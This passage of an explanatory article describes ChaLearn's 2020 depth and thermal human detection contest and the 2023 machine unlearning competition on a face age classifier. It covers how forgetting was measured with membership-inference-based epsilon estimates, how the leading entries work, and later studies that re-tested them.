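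ChaLearn's other 2020 contest tried to avoid the problem through the choice of camera. Entrants had to find people in images from depth sensors, which record distance, and thermal cameras, which record heat. In its *Challenge description* (2020), ChaLearn argues that the "safest bet" is to move away from sensors that capture identity. The joint paper, *ChaLearn LAP 2020 Challenge on Identity Preserved Human Detection*, reports more than 112,000 pairs of depth and thermal images. The organisers also recorded in colour, but only to help them label the data.

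This protects privacy better than deleting photos later, because a company can't leak a face it never recorded. It suits a care home that needs to know whether someone has fallen, but not systems that have to read expressions, such as those in much of Escalera's own research. The contest also took this privacy for granted. It scored how accurately the software located people, and entrants did not have to test whether anyone could still identify those people.

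## What did the 2023 unlearning competition show?

The organisers wanted better unlearning algorithms and a rigorous way to measure them that other researchers could also use. In the findings paper, which Escalera co-authored, Triantafillou and colleagues report that several entries beat the earlier algorithms they were compared with, although the winning entry did not transfer easily to other data. The measure is stricter than the usual tests, but applying it properly takes thousands of trained models, more than the organisers could manage in the competition itself.

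### The task

Entrants had to make an age predictor forget some of its training photos. The predictor was a ResNet-18, a small and widely used image classifier, which the organisers had trained to sort photos of faces into ten age groups. The photos came from CASIA-SURF, a dataset that Escalera had helped to create for research on spotting fake faces. The model chose the right age group for 98.98 per cent of its training photos and 96.43 per cent of the test photos. The forget set made up about 2 per cent of the training data. No one's photos appeared in both the forget set and the retain set.

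Entrants never saw the photos or the model. They submitted code to Kaggle, which ran it 512 times within an eight-hour limit. That left less than a minute for each run, roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take. The organisers also kept the details of their attack secret so that nobody could design a method just to defeat it. For the final ranking, they ran the entries again with a different forget set.

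The competition ran from September to November 2023 and attracted 1,338 people from 72 countries, in 1,121 teams. That is about thirty times as many teams as reached the final phase of the 2020 face recognition contest. It was the first competition for 500 of the participants. One of Escalera's main arguments for competitions is that they draw people to a problem, and this one clearly did.

### How the organisers measured forgetting

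In her 2024 talk, Triantafillou explains the measure as a guessing game. Someone secretly picks either an unlearned model or a retrained one, and an attacker has to guess which it is. If the attacker does no better than chance over about a thousand rounds, the unlearning has worked, at least against that attacker.

Comparing millions of weights would be impractical, so the attacker gets only one number from each model. For a photo of Marta, for example, the organisers run the photo through 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained ones, and record each model's confidence in her correct age group. If the unlearned models still retain information about the photo, their confidence will tend to be higher. The attacker can then choose a cutoff and label every model above it as unlearned. Some unlearning methods produce confidences that cluster in the middle of the retrained models' range, so the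 organisers also tried attacks with two cutoffs to catch these.

An attack can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that it calls retrained, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it calls unlearned. Triantafillou and colleagues use these rates to estimate $\varepsilon$, the number that says how far unlearning falls short of retraining:

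$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$

This follows from the definition of unlearning given earlier. Let $R$ be the set of models that the attacker calls retrained. A retrained model falls into $R$ with probability $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ and an unlearned one with probability $\mathrm{FPR}$, so the definition requires $1-\mathrm{FNR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the second fraction. The same argument applied to the set of models that the attacker calls unlearned gives the first.

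If $\delta=0$, the false positive rate is 0.1 and the false negative rate is 0.2, then the two logarithms are $\ln(0.9/0.2)\approx1.50$ and $\ln(0.8/0.1)\approx2.08$, so $\hat\varepsilon$ is about 2.08. For an attacker who guesses at random, both rates are 0.5, which gives $\hat\varepsilon=0$.

The organisers try many cutoffs for each photo and keep the largest $\hat\varepsilon$, because a weak attacker's failure is little evidence of privacy. They then give the photo points, halving them for every full 0.5 in $\hat\varepsilon$. A photo with $\hat\varepsilon = 2.08$ has its points halved four times, so it earns a sixteenth of what a perfectly forgotten photo earns. The forgetting score $F$ is the average number of points per photo in the forget set.

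A method could forget everything by wrecking the model, so the final score also takes accuracy into account:

$$\text{Score}=F\times\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{retain}}(M_u)}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{retain}}(M_r)}\times\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{test}}(M_u)}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{test}}(M_r)}.$$

If the unlearned models get 94 per cent of the retained photos and 88 per cent of the test photos right, compared with 99 and 96 per cent for the retrained models, the method loses about 13 per cent of its forgetting score.

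This formula weights forgetting heavily. A method that moved every photo up by one step would double $F$, so it could lose a quarter of its accuracy on both sets and still score higher. A company would probably not accept that trade-off.

Averaging over the forget set is a bigger problem for privacy, because each person has their own right to erasure. When Triantafillou and colleagues looked at individual photos, they found some that all twelve methods they examined had trouble forgetting. A good average doesn't help the people in those photos. The organisers had considered scoring methods by their worst photo, but they worried that this would be too pessimistic, and many methods scored similarly on it. These reasons make sense for ranking algorithms, but a regulator would want to know about the worst cases.

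### How the leading methods work

Most of the top entries first damage the model's memory of the forget set and then repair its general performance by training on the retain set. Triantafillou and colleagues call these the "erase" and "repair" phases.

The winning method, Fanchuan, first pushes the model's predictions on the forgotten photos towards equal probabilities for all ten age groups. It then runs eight rounds in which it adjusts the model's outputs on forgotten photos relative to those on retained photos, then trains on the retained photos to restore accuracy.

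Kookmin, which came second, chooses which weights to reset by calculating how each would have to change for the model to do better on the retain set and worse on the forget set. Among the weights in the convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, it gives new random values to the 30 per cent with the smallest calculated changes. It then trains the model on the retain set, using a learning rate ten times as high for the reset weights as for the other convolutional weights.

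Sebastian, in fourth place, is much more drastic. It resets the 99 per cent of weights closest to zero, then retrains the model on the retain set while pushing its predictions to be about as uncertain as the original model's. This can work because a trained network often relies heavily on a small share of its weights.

The Euclid Team, which came sixth, combined resetting with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. The new model first imitates the original on photos outside the training set, then trains on the retain set. This restores accuracy quickly, but the original model learned from the forgotten people and could pass on some of their influence.

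### Did they beat earlier methods?

Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top eight entries with SCRUB and other existing methods, using a much more thorough version of the competition's evaluation. Several entries beat all the existing methods on forgetting alone and on the final score. The simplest baseline, fine-tuning, which continues training on the retain set, had the lowest forgetting score. Its models still got 93.6 per cent of the photos they were meant to forget right, compared with 85.6 per cent for retrained models.

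The two entries that forgot best, Sebastian and Forget, came fourth and eighth in the official ranking, which also counted accuracy. Sebastian lost more accuracy than any other method.

The comparison favours the competition entries, because their designers had spent weeks improving their scores on this measure. The organisers tried to compensate by tuning the older methods on the final score too, but searched only a small grid of settings. They acknowledge the advantage and point out that researchers may have designed the older methods for other purposes. They also found that methods with similar accuracy on the forgotten photos could have very different forgetting scores, so a method that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

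The organisers then tried the methods on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters, where the task was again to forget certain people's contributions. They made the dataset the same size as the face data to help the old settings carry over. Some of the top entries still beat the older methods, but others did worse than one that retrains the model with random labels on the forget set. Sebastian was by far the best with its original settings. The organisers could not find good settings for Fanchuan in their small search. More tuning might have changed the ranking, but a company that has to tune a method for every new dataset loses some of the time that unlearning was supposed to save.

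### What an evaluation costs

In the findings paper, a single estimate of the forgetting score compares 1,024 unlearned models with 1,024 retrained ones. Triantafillou and colleagues repeated this 20 times to see how much the score varies by chance. The table shows how many models they would have to train for each version of the evaluation, and what happened to the scores.

| Version | Original models | Retrained models | Effect on forgetting scores |
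|---|---|---|---|
| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 | The standard for comparison |
| Random draws from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 | Similar scores, same ranking |
| One set of models, used every time | 1,024 | 1,024 | Similar scores, same ranking |
| One original model, used every time | 1 | 1,024 | Winner's score too low |

Researchers can train 95 per cent fewer models and get much the same result. The competition, however, used the version that needed the least computation, with one original model and 512 retrained ones. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that this hurt Fanchuan because the method adds no random noise. If it starts from the same model every time, its results may be too alike to cover the natural variety among retrained models. Fanchuan still won, but the shortcut may have changed how other entries ranked.

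Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, explain why more runs cannot repair this flaw. Suppose researchers train $I$ original models and run an unlearning method $J$ times on each. The variance of their average result is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance that comes from the original model and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance that comes from chance in the unlearning. Increasing $J$ shrinks only the second term. For UNSIR, an older method that they tested on forgetting whole classes of images, $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ for accuracy on the forget set averaged 38.6, in squared percentage points. With a single original model, the result would therefore have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points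 even after endless runs. They did not test the winning entries, but the competition had the same design, with $I=1$ and $J=512$. They also say that the findings paper relied on single original models, which is unfair to its main experiments.

If a company needs a thousand retrained models to check that its model has forgotten Marta, it would do better to retrain once without her data and use that model. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a company could test a method thoroughly once and then rely on it for later requests. This makes sense only if the method performs predictably on new data and new forget sets, and the handwriting experiment gives little reason to assume it will.

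### Later tests of the winners and the measure

The findings paper covers only two datasets and one type of model. In the face data, nearly all the forgotten photos also came from the most common age group. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Deep Unlearn*, which appeared at a European security conference in 2025. They compared 18 methods, including the competition's top seven entries, on nine combinations of five image datasets and two types of model. One task was again to predict age from faces. They tried 300 settings for each method and started from ten different original models.

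Kookmin was the most reliable method. It was in the best group for resisting an ordinary membership inference attack in all nine combinations, and for matching a retrained model's accuracy in eight. Fanchuan was in the best group in only five and six, respectively. The fifth-placed entry, which Triantafillou and colleagues had left out because they couldn't reproduce it, did almost as well as Kookmin. It swaps the rows and columns of the convolutional weights, then trains on the retain set, and was on average more than ten times as fast as retraining. Both this entry and Kookmin also resisted a stronger attack tailored to each image.

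Even Kookmin can lose a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, one of its models got an average of 38 per cent of the test images right, compared with 55 per cent for retraining. The attack was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Fanchuan kept the 55 per cent accuracy, but the attack was right 54 per cent of the time, so a company would have to weigh accuracy against privacy.

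Cadet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did well, especially on accuracy, whereas it had the lowest forgetting score in the findings paper. The results probably differ because Cadet and colleagues tuned it more carefully and ranked the methods mainly with a weaker attack.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, are more critical of fine-tuning. They use membership inference attacks to calculate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, so a large bound shows that the unlearning is poor, but a small one shows only that these attacks found nothing. The bounds were very small for methods with mathematical guarantees, but large for fine-tuning and for a method that alternates between undoing what the model learned from the forget set and training on the rest of the data. Many competition entries use similar steps. Combining steps may work better than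 using each one alone, but the entries have no guarantee, so a better attack could lower their good scores.

The choice of forget set also matters. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises nearly all unlearning research for testing on randomly chosen examples without considering how strongly the model has memorised each one. The competition's measure partly addresses this criticism by attacking each photo separately, but it then averages the results, which hides the differences between photos.

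Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, estimated how much each image had influenced the model and left the least influential ones out of the unlearning. With the top competition methods, this cut the running time by up to half, with little change in accuracy or in the success of membership inference attacks. They could leave out fewer images on CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer examples, so each image matters more. For the same reason, people in rare age groups may be harder to forget than the competition's results suggest.

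They also used the competition's official measure, but with only 20 pairs of models, so their scores are not comparable with the original ones. They had to use different images because CASIA-SURF is no longer free. Anyone can still download the scoring code, but repeating the original task requires paying for the photos. This is a setback for the aim of a shared standard and for Escalera's hope that competitions leave lasting benchmarks.

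The leading methods have had some success outside image classification. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) tested Fanchuan and Kookmin on systems that predict what a customer will buy next. Both worked well in these early experiments, including when removing sensitive items from grocery data. Kookmin's predictions were closer to those of a retrained model, while Fanchuan took only about six seconds to forget one user.

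### Follow-up work in Barcelona

Escalera does not seem to have published another paper on unlearning since the findings paper. Julio Jacques Junior has continued the work at the University of Barcelona by supervising student theses. Noriega Vázquez (2024) tested two simple unlearning methods on a task similar to the competition's, predicting age from photos of people of different sexes and ethnicities.

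Jutglar Puig (2025) developed a method called Regret in *Regularization-Based Machine Unlearning*, a master's thesis supervised by Jacques Junior and Nahuel Statuto. He compared it with fine-tuning and with Fanchuan, the competition winner. Regret was slightly better than fine-tuning, but Fanchuan clearly beat both across four datasets and two types of model. Fanchuan did better here than in the handwriting experiment or the tests by Cadet and colleagues, but Jutglar Puig used his own implementation of it and his own measure, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

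Gil Hernández studied which examples are hard to forget. He built forget sets in four ways, ranging from random selection to using image similarity to choose deliberately difficult examples. He applied fine-tuning, with and without disturbing the model's last layer, and found that the choice of forget set strongly affected how well the unlearning worked.
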